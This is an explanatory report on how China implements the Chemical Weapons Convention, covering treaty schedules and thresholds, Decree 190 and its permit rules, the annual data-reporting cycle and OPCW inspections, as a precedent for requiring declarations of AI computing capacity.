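# China's chemical industry declarations and OPCW inspections, and what they show about declaring computing capacity

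## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of civilian chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons. It has been in force since 29 April 1997 and had 193 member states in July 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a page by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose staff body, the Technical Secretariat, checks that members comply with the treaty. Each year governments report to the OPCW which civilian plants on their territory handled certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of those plants to check the reports.

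China says it has more declared plants and has received more inspections than any other OPCW member. Its record therefore provides extensive evidence of how a government gets commercial firms to disclose their activities to an international body. It is also relevant to the newer question of whether China could make companies with large computing facilities declare what they have. Using the record this way requires knowing what chemical plants must report, to whom, and under whose law.

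### Why a weapons treaty reaches ordinary factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose, because many chemicals that go into weapons also go into pesticides, medicines and plastics. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane and polycarbonate. Under Article II, a toxic chemical or a precursor (a reactant used at any stage of making a toxic chemical) is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

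Inspectors can check where a chemical is, who makes it, how much there is, and whether the amounts suit the company's stated business, but they cannot directly observe what the chemical is for. A chart in the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) links sulphur mustard (mustard gas), its precursor thiodiglycol, and thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical, to show how close chemical weapons are to civilian industry. Each of the three is on a different one of the treaty's three lists.

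Article VI gives every state the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, each state must accept verification of the chemicals on the Convention's lists, the facilities that handle them and certain other plants, through yearly declarations and access for inspectors. To protect industry, the article also requires the Technical Secretariat to avoid undue intrusion into permitted work, and forbids applying the rules in a way that hampers economic or technological development.

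### The classes of chemicals and plants

The lists are called Schedules, and a chemical's place on them depends on how useful it would be for weapons and how much legitimate commercial use it has. Schedule 1 covers the weapons themselves and closely related chemicals, including sarin, VX, the sulphur mustards and ricin. These have little or no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. With small exceptions, it must make them at a single facility where no reaction vessel exceeds 100 litres. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, comes closest to having an everyday use, in diagnostic tests. The treaty waives the usual 30 days' notice when one member sends another 5 milligrams or less of it for medical or diagnostic use.

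Schedule 2 consists mainly of precursors that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. The OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022) describes one Schedule 2 chemical as a flame retardant for polyester fabrics, furnishings, curtains and cars, and several related chemicals are used in polyurethane foam. These chemicals are listed because, like sarin and VX, they contain a phosphorus atom bonded to one small carbon group. A separate OPCW brochure describes another Schedule 2 chemical as a raw material for tiamulin, a veterinary antibiotic. The precursors make up Part B of the Schedule. Part A is a short list of toxic chemicals, one of which, the incapacitating agent BZ, is marked with an asterisk and has the strictest limits.

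Plants make Schedule 3 chemicals in very large quantities, and the declaration form has a band for plants that make more than 100,000 tonnes of a single chemical in a year. The schedule includes phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine. Manufacturers use triethanolamine in detergents, medicinal soaps and cosmetics, according to an OPCW brochure (2009).

The widest class, discrete organic chemicals, has no list. It covers any carbon compound with its own name, formula and registry number, such as aspirin, but excludes carbon's oxides and sulphides and the metal carbonates. A plant site that synthesises unscheduled discrete organic chemicals above the treaty's thresholds is an "other chemical production facility", or OCPF. If the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, it is a PSF chemical and a lower threshold applies. The weedkiller glyphosate is a PSF chemical. It has a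 carbon-phosphorus bond much like the one in the flame retardants, but it stays off Schedule 2 because members agreed to read "methyl" literally, as a methyl group with nothing else attached. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) explains this decision.

The treaty covers some factories that make none of the listed chemicals because, according to India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, such plants "can easily be misused" to make chemical weapons. "Easily" is probably an overstatement for an aspirin plant. It is more accurate for a site that already works with phosphorus and fluorine, since sarin contains both. The treaty exempts sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons.

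### Thresholds

A plant must be declared when its yearly quantities pass a declaration threshold, and is open to routine inspection when they pass an inspection threshold. The figures below come from the treaty's Verification Annex. Parts VI to VIII are taken from the OPCW text, and Part IX from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Class | What counts | Declaration: more than | Inspection: more than |
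|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production for permitted purposes | No minimum at the single small-scale facility or the one protective-purposes facility; 100 g at other facilities | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, Part A, with asterisk (BZ) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, Part A, others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, Part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
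| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, discrete organic chemicals | Production by synthesis, whole site combined | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, PSF chemicals | Production by synthesis of one PSF chemical at a plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and a little under seven times for Schedule 3 and PSF chemicals. For other discrete organic chemicals, the two thresholds are the same. *Thresholds*, by the Indian authority NACWC, describes the inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds, which is correct only for Schedule 2. Because of the gap between the thresholds, a state must declare a PSF plant that makes between 30 and 200 tonnes, but inspectors cannot routinely visit it unless the site as a whole also makes more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic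 chemicals.

The years that count toward declaration also differ by category. A site must be declared if it handled enough of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the previous three years or expects to next year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the site must have met the threshold last year or expect to meet it next year. For OCPFs, only last year counts.

States also need not declare mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. For the toxic chemicals in Part A of Schedule 2, the cut-off is 1 per cent, with a partial exemption up to 10 per cent for small amounts. Discrete organic chemicals have no concentration cut-off.

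The Convention requires much less detail for each successive class of site. For a Schedule 2 site, a state declares the exact amount of each chemical, the plant's capacity, and the purpose, down to the type of product or the countries that received exports. For a Schedule 3 site, it gives a tonnage range instead of the exact amount. OCPF declarations cover the widest variety of factories but contain the least detail. They give the site's name, owner and address, its main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a very broad output range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Part IX does not require the state to name the individual chemicals.

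### The two annual deadlines

Declarations on past activities are due within 90 days after the calendar year ends. They cover Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, the yearly update of the OCPF list, and national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. A trading company with no factory does not have to be declared as a plant site, but its shipments count towards the national totals, so the government needs data from traders as well as manufacturers.

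Declarations on anticipated activities are due 60 days before the year begins, and only for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. For Schedule 2 they include the periods when the plant expects to be working with the chemical. If a company changes its plans later, the state must declare the additional activity at least five days before it starts. (Schedule 1 facilities follow a separate timetable, with forecasts due 90 days ahead.)

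Forecasts for 2026 were due by 1 November 2025. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 38 states, including China, that met the deadline. Three of the 38 reported that they expected to have nothing to declare. The list does not show whether an absent state was late or had no such plants.

### From company to state to OPCW

The treaty binds states, so a Chinese company that makes triethanolamine has no direct obligation to the OPCW. It has to file a report with its own government only if national law requires it. Article VII therefore requires each state to adopt the measures needed to carry out its obligations. Each state must prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. It must also set up a national authority as the point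 of contact with the OPCW, and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed to implement the treaty.

Companies report to the national authority, or to whichever offices collect data for it, and the state compiles their reports into a declaration. Governments largely decide for themselves how to collect the data. The OPCW notes in its handbook that the members' guidelines on national totals cover how states report data and "do not dictate how" they collect it.

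The Technical Secretariat also sends questions about a declaration through the state, not directly to the company. If an error or gap leaves it unable to work out whether it may inspect a facility, it writes to the state, sends a reminder after 60 days, and informs the OPCW's Executive Council if 90 days pass without a reply.

The Technical Secretariat compares each country's declared exports with its partners' declared imports, which can expose weak national data collection. The figures often disagree. The first possible cause the OPCW lists is a lack of effective legislation allowing a country's authorities to collect the data. Other possible causes include shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, and confusion over units, so a mismatch alone does not prove that a government is failing to track its companies' trade.

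Existing trade controls may not be enough either. Hong Kong already licensed imports and exports of scheduled chemicals when officials told its Legislative Council that the city's controls fell short of the treaty's requirements and proposed a new law. The United States ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999), which would require American firms to report and to admit inspectors, were still a proposal more than two years later, with public comments due in August 1999.

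China ratified on the same day as the United States, four days before the treaty took effect. It had already issued a domestic regulation in 1995. The national Implementation Office, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs the system from day to day. MIIT's current implementing rules, *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), include carrying out the treaty among their stated aims and apply to anyone who produces, trades, uses, imports or exports monitored chemicals. Hong Kong and Macao make their own rules and submit their declarations through Beijing.

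The Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology passed the rules on to its local offices in *关于转发《〈中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例〉实施细则》的通知*. It described the companies at the bottom of the chain as chemical, pharmaceutical and pesticide firms, many of them small, scattered and unevenly equipped, and told the offices to identify exactly which ones were in their areas.

### How the Chinese categories fit the treaty

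Chinese law sorts "monitored chemicals" ("controlled chemicals" in some official translations) into four categories. Categories 1, 2 and 3 correspond to Schedules 1, 2 and 3. Category 4 corresponds to the unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, including PSF chemicals, that make a site an OCPF.

A 2021 draft revision of China's implementing rules for controlled chemicals, MIIT's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, allows production of Category 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, drug-making or protection, and only in small facilities that the ministry designates. These limits match the treaty's Schedule 1 regime almost word for word. The draft also sets stricter rules for Category 4 chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

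The trial specification *全国监控化学品数据申报和《禁止化学武器公约》宣布工作规范（试行）* sets similar rules for company filings. Companies must report on the past year if they produce chemicals in Categories 2, 3 or 4, process or consume Category 2 chemicals, or import or export chemicals in Categories 2 or 3. They must file forecasts only for producing, processing or consuming Category 2 chemicals and for producing Category 3 chemicals, which are the activities the treaty requires a state to declare.

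China's Category 3 is wider than the treaty's Schedule 3. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists chemicals added to Category 3 in 1998, but the treaty's own lists did not change until 2019, when members added chemicals to Schedule 1. The 1998 additions must therefore have been China's own choice, which means China has gone beyond the treaty's list at least once in deciding which chemicals its companies must account for.

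Requiring companies to declare computing capacity would involve many of the same steps, including defining the facilities, setting a threshold and a date, and passing a law that covers compute operators (the companies that run data centres with large numbers of AI chips, for themselves or for customers). China has done all of this for chemicals and has succeeded in making plants report, so its experience may help show whether and how compute operators could be made to report.

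## The 1995 regulation and the permits that plants need

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 190 on 27 December 1995, and it took effect the same day. It required chemical companies to report to the Chinese government 16 months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The decree, titled *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995) in one English translation, has 27 short articles, none of which mentions the treaty. Article 1 lists its aims as stronger administration of monitored chemicals, public safety and environmental protection.

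China had signed the treaty in 1993, and the decree was almost certainly preparation for it. The decree's categories follow the treaty's Schedules, and exporters must obtain a promise that their goods will not be used in chemical weapons. But the companies' legal duties come from the decree and would have applied even if China had never ratified the treaty.

### What Decree 190 requires of companies

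Article 3 defines Categories 1 to 3 by whether the chemicals could serve as chemical weapons, as their precursors, or as the main raw materials for making them. Category 4 covers "specific organic chemicals" other than explosives and pure hydrocarbons. The decree contains no chemical names or tonnages. The names are in a separate list, which the ministry in charge of the chemical industry proposes and the State Council approves, so the government can add a chemical without amending the decree.

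Article 5 requires anyone who makes, trades or uses monitored chemicals to report information, data and purposes to the central or provincial authorities and accept their supervision. The later rules on company filings build on this requirement. The duty to report purposes matters because the treaty defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. Under Article 19, users must keep to the purpose they reported unless the office that approved the original use approves a change. Users of Category 1 and 2 chemicals must also report how much they consume and how much final product they make from it, which lets officials check whether the amounts are consistent.

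Articles 7 and 8 require a special permit to make a Category 2 or 3 chemical, or a Category 4 chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. They also require any company that wants to build, expand or convert a plant for these chemicals to get the ministry's approval before construction starts and again before production starts.

Neither the decree nor the current implementing rules set a minimum tonnage for the permit. A plant making five tonnes of triethanolamine a year therefore needs one, although the treaty requires China to declare such a plant only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. The permits give the government a record of small producers, including those that may later grow past the treaty's threshold.

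Article 26 required companies that already made, traded or used the chemicals in 1995 to go through the same formalities as new ones. Under other articles, companies must keep monitored chemicals in dedicated warehouses with a named person in charge, log what enters and leaves, and report any loss or theft immediately to the police and the provincial authorities.

### Trade through designated companies

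Under Articles 14 to 18, a factory can import or export a Category 1, 2 or 3 chemical only by hiring a company that the chemical and foreign-trade ministries have designated for this trade. The same restriction covers production technology and special equipment for Category 2 and 3 chemicals.

To import a Category 2 or 3 chemical, the designated company sends the chemical ministry an explanation and proof of the final use. To export one, it needs a guarantee from the importing country's government, or a body acting for it, that the goods will not be used in chemical weapons or transferred to a third country. Once the ministry approves, the company applies to the trade ministry for a licence. Category 1 shipments also need the State Council's approval.

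MIIT's 2018 implementing rules (Order 48) require the foreign government's guarantee to state the chemical's name, quantity and final use, and the end user's name and address. MIIT has 20 working days to decide on a Category 2 or 3 shipment. Each designated company must also tell MIIT which managers are responsible for the trade and supply copies of the identity cards of the staff who sign the contracts.

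This arrangement also helps China prepare its declarations, because the government can get national import and export totals from the designated companies without asking every factory that bought or sold abroad.

Within China, only Category 2 chemicals have a comparable system. Decree 190 originally required buyers to use designated sellers. Order 48 uses permits instead. A company that trades in these chemicals must check the permit of each company it buys from or sells to and keep a copy. The table shows which approvals each category needs under the decree and Order 48.

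| Chemicals | To produce | To use or trade within China | To import or export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | MIIT approval, and only at a small facility that MIIT designates | MIIT approval to use, and purchase from a designated producer | Designated company and State Council approval |
| Category 2 | Construction approval, acceptance check and production permit | Provincial permit, valid for five years | Designated company and MIIT approval |
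| Category 3 | Construction approval, acceptance check and production permit | No permit | Designated company and MIIT approval |
| Category 4 with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Construction approval, acceptance check and production permit | No permit | No permit under these rules |
| Other Category 4 | Filing with the province before production starts | No permit | No permit under these rules |

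### How the rules changed after 1995

The Ministry of Chemical Industry, whose role in this system MIIT later took over, issued the first implementing rules on 10 March 1997, seven weeks before the treaty took effect. They created the five-year production permit and set 11 conditions for getting one. Article 53 of the rules also stated that OPCW inspectors would visit companies' facilities once China had ratified the treaty and it was in force.

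The State Council amended Decree 190 on 8 January 2011, in a decision that changed or repealed a batch of regulations. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on the Administration of Chemicals* (2011) did not change the duties to report and to obtain permits. The only visible change is in Article 25, which now refers to a newer public-order statute. The decree still gives responsibility to "the department in charge of chemical industry", which today means MIIT.

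The 2018 revision of the implementing rules was much larger. MIIT's drafters gave two reasons in a note published with the draft. First, the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons was nearly complete, so the OPCW was shifting its attention to industry. China had more industrial facilities liable to inspection than any other country, and the drafters wrote that the shift affected it most. Second, the 1997 rules were incomplete on the conditions, procedures and time limits for permits. They required the ministry to review an application "promptly", for example, but didn't specify a number of days. The government was also reforming its approval procedures in general, and the drafters wanted the rules to match the national laws on licensing and penalties.

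MIIT began work on the revision in 2016. It commissioned research, visited companies, held four meetings with provincial and city officials, and asked companies and industry associations for written comments. It then invited public comments from 13 March to 13 April 2018. The draft covered nine types of approval, with MIIT deciding five and local authorities four, and the drafters stressed that none was new. The revision spelled out companies' duties during OPCW inspections and dropped the detailed rules on storage and transport because China's hazardous-chemicals regulations already covered them.

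The final version, Order 48, differs from the draft in some details. For example, permits to trade or use Category 2 chemicals last five years, not the three proposed in the draft. MIIT adopted the rules in June 2018, and they replaced the 1997 rules on 1 January 2019.

The list of chemicals changed next, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its *List of Various Chemicals Subject to Supervision and Control* (2020) on 3 June 2020. The new list took effect the same day and gives each chemical's category, name and registry number. The ministry probably meant it at least partly to bring Chinese law into line with the 2019 additions to Schedule 1.

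There is no sign of a revision to Decree 190 in 2025 or 2026. In August 2025, a database of chemical law still listed the 2011 version as in force. The State Council's 2025 legislative plan names 30 regulations to write or revise, and Decree 190 is not among them. It is also not among the 24 in the 2026 plan, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The decree is also missing from both plans' longer lists of regulations at an earlier stage of preparation.

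These plans do not completely rule out a minor change to the decree's wording. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, told a press conference in May 2026 that the government had reviewed all its more than 600 regulations, and had amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 in seven batches. One of those batches could have included such a change, but the decree itself survived. On 29 October 2026, MIIT cited both Decree 190 and its implementing rules as the legal basis for a draft guide on export controls, with comments due by 28 November.

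A newer law also affects many of the same plants. China adopted the Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law on 27 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law of the People's Republic of China Officially Released* (2025). It covers the safety of producing, storing, using, trading and transporting hazardous chemicals, so a plant that makes a poisonous monitored chemical must follow both this law and the 1995 regulation.

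### One plant from application to permit

Suppose a company wants to build a plant to make triethanolamine, a Category 3 chemical. Under Order 48, it first sends an application form and supporting documents to the industry department of the province where it will build. The department has 20 working days from receiving the complete file to review it and add an opinion. MIIT then has 20 working days to decide, and must explain any refusal in writing. If the company starts building without this approval, the province can order it to stop work and dismantle the plant.

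After finishing construction, the company has 40 working days to apply for an acceptance check. The provincial department carries out the check and sends the result to MIIT for approval. The consultation draft from March 2018 listed what a team of experts would examine: the plant's capacity, how it analyses concentrations and measures output, its original records and ledgers, and its procedures for carrying out the Convention. The final rules leave out this list but keep the main grounds for failing a plant. These include serious concealment or false documents, and a rated capacity of 150 per cent or more of the design capacity, presumably because a plant with that much extra capacity is no longer the one that MIIT approved. A company that fails has six months to fix the problems and apply again.

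The company can then apply for its production permit. The province sends experts to assess the site against a standard form, and has 20 working days to pass their findings and the application to MIIT. MIIT again has 20 working days to decide. If it approves, it issues a permit valid for five years. The company must apply to renew it six months before it expires, and has to meet the same conditions.

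These limits add up to 80 working days of official review, or about four months. The real wait is longer because Article 58 excludes time spent on on-site assessments, although officials must tell the applicant in writing how long these will take. The rules also set no deadline for completing the acceptance check.

### The ability to carry out the Convention

Most of the conditions for a production permit could apply to any chemical factory. Under Article 10 of Order 48, the applicant needs enough money, suitable premises and equipment, management systems and qualified staff, and must satisfy the local environmental and safety authorities. It must also have no record of illegally producing, trading or using monitored chemicals in the past five years.

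The fifth condition is that the applicant must be able to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company therefore has to satisfy MIIT that it can meet the treaty's requirements before it may legally produce anything, and again each time it renews its permit. Companies that use Category 2 chemicals must meet the same condition to get their own permits.

Order 48 does not define this ability, but the conditions in the 1997 rules suggest what it involves. An applicant then needed:

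- a full-time or part-time employee who knew how to compile data on monitored chemicals
- complete ledgers for production, storage and sales
- a site map, a sketch of the production process, an equipment layout and a list of key equipment
- sample production and sales records
- a legal representative who understood what the decree and the treaty required of companies

A company needs most of these things to file accurate data or to show inspectors around. The condition therefore probably tests a company's staff and records more than its chemistry.

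A company cannot lawfully operate without the permit, which gives the government considerable power over companies that cannot report. It is less clear what happens to a company that reports falsely. The clean-record condition covers illegal production, trade and use, but does not mention false data. MIIT could perhaps treat false data as evidence that a company lacks the ability to carry out the Convention, but no article in Order 48 provides for this.

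Order 48 also lacks the power, found in the 1997 rules, to withdraw a permit if a later check showed that the holder no longer met the conditions. Under Order 48, the conditions apply when a company first seeks a permit and when it renews. China's general licensing law may still allow officials to withdraw a permit in some cases.

### Producers that only have to file

A company that makes Category 4 chemicals containing no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, such as aspirin, needs no production permit. The second paragraph of Article 8 of Decree 190 only requires it to file a record of its new, expanded or converted plant with the provincial authorities before production starts. It does not need MIIT's approval to build, and nobody tests in advance whether it can carry out the Convention's requirements. It must still submit production data each year and admit OPCW inspectors if it exceeds the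 treaty's threshold.

Local governments may know less about these producers as a result. In April 2019, the Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology asked its local offices for a list of companies handling monitored chemicals, with each company's chemicals, capacity, equipment start date and the employee responsible for filing data. The offices had to list companies of any size that handled Category 1 to 3 chemicals or made Category 4 chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. They had to list other Category 4 companies only if they were above the size cut-off in China's industrial statistics.

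Leaving out small companies saves work, but company size is a poor guide to tonnage. A small company selling a cheap chemical could easily exceed the treaty's 200-tonne declaration threshold. It would still have to file under national law, but it would not appear on Xinjiang's list.

### State, private and foreign-owned companies

These duties apply regardless of who owns the plant. Decree 190 covers all production, trade and use of monitored chemicals within China, and no article exempts state-owned companies. Its ban on unlicensed production applies to any organisation or individual.

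Article 2 of the 1997 rules also explicitly covered wholly foreign-owned companies, two forms of joint venture between Chinese and foreign partners, and individual businesses. Order 48 drops this list and applies to anyone who carries out the activities in China. Only legal persons and unincorporated organisations can now apply for a production permit, which seems to prevent individuals from getting one in their own name. Individuals are still banned from producing without a permit.

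The system applies to foreign-owned plants in practice. Between 8 and 14 November 2026, for example, OPCW inspectors visited a Category 3 plant in Shanghai belonging to Mitsubishi Gas Chemical Engineering-Plastics, part of a Japanese group, and two Category 4 plants in Jiangsu province, run by Changshu Xinte Chemical and Zhangjiagang Beixing Chemical. MIIT reported that all three passed and that the information each company had submitted matched its operations.

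## How company data become a national declaration

OPCW inspectors who visit a Chinese plant check figures that the company first filed with the Chinese government. Officials at several levels review these figures before China sends them to the OPCW. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) described the process in its trial specification on company filings, which it issued and brought into force on 19 February 2025, according to ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025). The specification assigns tasks to companies and officials and sets most of their deadlines in working days.

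### The offices that do the work

An inter-ministerial joint meeting oversees how China carries out the treaty. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the meeting is responsible for studying major problems, adjusting the laws, coordinating OPCW verification and guiding the national management of monitored chemicals. It sets policy, while other bodies handle the company data.

The joint meeting held its seventh plenary session in Beijing on 21 May 2025 and called for closer coordination between ministries and provinces, according to GMT8 Press' *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). It also wanted to "promote the revision of the Regulations on the Management of Chemicals". That name is probably a loose translation of Decree 190's title. If so, the officials in charge of the treaty want to revise the decree, although the State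 Council left it out of its legislative plans for 2025 and 2026.

The Implementation Office in MIIT runs the declarations. It starts each round of data collection, activates companies' accounts in the online filing system, reviews the data from the provinces and compiles the national declaration.

The industry departments of the provinces, cities and counties are below it. MIIT's Order 48 makes these departments responsible for monitored chemicals in their areas, unless the local government gives the job to another office. It also requires each level of government to pay for the work from its own budget. Some areas with large chemical industries also have dedicated city and county offices for the treaty.

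MIIT has publicly acknowledged that some local authorities supervise weakly. Huai Jinpeng, then a vice-minister, listed this among China's difficulties in an article for the first OPCW Day, Huai (2016), *Implement CWC for Achievements in Chemistry Only to Benefit Human Beings*. An MIIT speech that December, *Endeavoring and Diligent in CWC Implementation* (2016), repeated the point and added that the local departments responsible for the treaty also had to keep industry growing and restructure it. The 2025 specification, with its fixed deadlines and designated reviewers, may be partly a response to this problem.

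### From the notice to the declaration

The specification sets out the same steps for both of the treaty's annual declarations. The legal sources MIIT cites for it include a notice the State Council issued in 1994, a year before Decree 190, on preparing to carry out the Convention.

1. The Implementation Office sends out a notice saying which data companies must file and by when. It does this by 15 June for activities planned for the following year, and by 30 November for activities in the year that is ending.
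2. Provincial departments have 10 working days from the notice to pass it to the cities, which pass it to the companies. Local officials also train companies in how to file.
3. Companies have 35 working days from the notice to enter their data in the online system. They then export the completed forms, stamp them with the company seal and send them up through the local offices to the province.
4. City officials do a first review, and the provincial department checks and combines the results. It has 50 working days from the notice to send its report to the Implementation Office, along with a list of sites that have closed permanently or dismantled their equipment.
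5. The Implementation Office reviews the data and returns anything wrong or doubtful. The province must get the company to correct it within 3 working days.
6. The Implementation Office compiles the declaration, obtains the necessary approvals and submits it to the OPCW through diplomatic channels.

All three periods run from the date of the notice, not from the end of the previous step. If the notice takes the full 10 working days to reach a company, the company has at most 25 working days left to file. City and provincial officials then share 15 working days for review, or more if companies file early.

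MIIT tested the online system in 2015 and put it into full use in 2016, to reduce the burden on companies and let officials at each level review filings as they came in. A company new to the system gets a code from its province, made up of two digits for the province, a letter for the city and a four-digit serial number. The company registers an account with its business licence and the details of the employee who files the data, and the Implementation Office activates the account. If that employee leaves or the site changes its name, the company has a month to report the change.

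Under Order 48, when a company has plants in several provinces, each subordinate unit files where its plant is, and headquarters can't send one combined filing. The officials who review the data are therefore the ones who can visit the plant. Producers and users of Category 1 chemicals are an exception and report directly to MIIT.

### The 2025–26 cycle

The first complete cycle under the specification began with the notice due in June 2025. The table shows the latest date for each step if the Implementation Office sent both notices on the last permitted day. The January and February dates are approximate because they depend on how China arranged its working days around the New Year holiday.

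| Step | Activities planned for 2026 | Activities during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Office sends notice | 15 June 2025 | 30 November 2025 |
| Provinces pass it on | 27 June 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| Companies file | 1 August 2025 | About 19 January 2026 |
| Provinces report | 22 August 2025 | About 9 February 2026 |
| Treaty deadline | 1 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
| China submits | 31 October 2025 | By 31 March 2026 |

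Companies therefore have to forecast their production five months before the year begins. Under the specification, they should take account of market demand, maintenance and production plans, but a forecast that early will often be wrong. For past activities, companies can prepare in December but can't complete their annual totals until the year ends, which leaves only about 12 working days in January.

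The Implementation Office has the longest single period in the process. It had about ten weeks to review the forecasts for 2026 and about seven, including the Spring Festival holiday, to review the 2025 data. During the review, it can return doubtful entries to the companies.

OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists China's submission dates. China submitted its declaration for 2024 on 21 March 2025, ten days before the deadline. Its forecasts for 2026 arrived one day before their deadline.

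By the end of March 2026, 90 states with something to declare for 2024 had submitted their declarations, 21 of them late. Belgium was one day late and Denmark 16 days. Kuwait submitted its main data on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. China was on time despite having one of the largest sets of data to collect. This is good evidence that its companies and local offices work to the central government's timetable, but submission dates alone cannot show whether the data are correct.

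China has a longer record of punctuality by its own account. Huai wrote that it had submitted 37 declarations on time by April 2016.

### How officials check the data

Each company must appoint an employee to fill in the data. This person must have some knowledge of chemistry and chemical engineering, and must know the relevant laws, the main contents of the treaty and the OPCW's handbook. They should also stay in the job for a reasonable time. Xinjiang's industry department had already asked for such a person in 2019, and the specification makes this a national requirement.

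A second person must review the filing, either the company's legal representative (whom Chinese law treats as acting for the company) or a representative of the facility. The reviewer checks that the site's name, owner and address match its licences, and that the figures for production, use and trade match what actually happened. A senior person therefore shares responsibility for the figures with the employee who entered them.

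City officials check that companies in their area have filed completely, accurately and on time. If they think it necessary, they can have county officials or the management committee of a chemical industrial park verify the data on site. The specification does not require a visit to every plant or set a minimum number of visits.

The provincial reviewer, who must also know some chemistry, concentrates on five items: production capacity, output, the main activities of each workshop, product group codes and the number of workshops. These are largely the items that OPCW inspectors most often find wrong. The reviewer compares the company's figures for each item with those from other years and with those of other companies making similar products. A plant that reported 300 tonnes for several years and then 3,000 would stand out. So would a plant that produced far less than its competitors with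 similar equipment.

The reviewer also compares the filing with the company's permits, including the approval to build the plant and the results of its acceptance check. This can expose an approved workshop that the company left out of its filing, or output that is implausible for the approved capacity.

The comparison is less useful for companies that make only Category 4 chemicals without phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because they need no production permit. Officials have only the record that the company filed with the province before production started. Category 4 accounts for most of China's declared facilities, so for many plants officials probably rely mainly on comparisons across years and between companies.

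Some provinces and cities also inspect companies at random. Chongqing's economy and information commission planned to draw two companies by lot in 2025, or 18 per cent of the city's monitored-chemical companies, and visit them between June and September. At that rate, a company could expect a random check about once every five or six years. The commission could check the data that companies had filed and the records they had kept, among other things.

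### Counting one site

The specification's appendix explains how to fill in the forms, and many of its rules settle what counts as one plant or one chemical. The treaty distinguishes between a plant site and the individual plants on it, which the Chinese forms call workshops. A company must give every declared workshop its own code and keep the same name and code from year to year. The name must also match the one in the briefing the company gives inspectors when they arrive.

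For Category 4 chemicals, the forms ask how many workshops a site has and how many of them are PSF workshops. A PSF workshop is one that made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical during the previous calendar year. Suppose a site has three workshops with the following output:

| Workshop | PSF chemical A | PSF chemical B | Chemical C (not PSF) | PSF workshop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 tonnes | 10 tonnes | None | Yes |
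| 2 | 25 tonnes | 25 tonnes | None | No |
| 3 | None | None | 120 tonnes | No |

Workshop 1 qualifies because of chemical A. Workshop 2 does not qualify because it made no more than 25 tonnes of either PSF chemical, although its total of 50 tonnes was almost as much as workshop 1's. Workshop 3 counts towards the number of workshops even if it closed in June, because it produced something that year. The company therefore enters three workshops, one of them PSF.

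The site made 225 tonnes in total, which is above the 200-tonne threshold for routine inspection. If workshop 3 had made only 60 tonnes, the total would have been 165 tonnes. China would still have had to declare the site because of workshop 1, but the site would not have been open to routine inspection.

Declarations count only the weight of the pure chemical. A company enters the physical quantity and its average concentration over the year, and the system multiplies them, so 100 tonnes of a product at 60 per cent concentration counts as 60 tonnes. Companies that produce the same amount of a chemical therefore report the same figure, even if they sell it at different strengths.

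Another rule is meant to prevent double counting when one Category 4 chemical is an ingredient of another. The company reports only the amount of the ingredient that it sells or sends to another workshop, not the amount used up in the same workshop. Two companies with the same final output could therefore report different totals if they divide the work between workshops differently.

### The catalogue of organic chemicals

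A company also has to recognise that its product belongs in Category 4, which is difficult because the category is defined by a description and has no complete list. Staff at a dye or fragrance maker may not expect a weapons treaty to cover their product. The company also has to give each chemical a product group code from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook*, and some products fit several codes.

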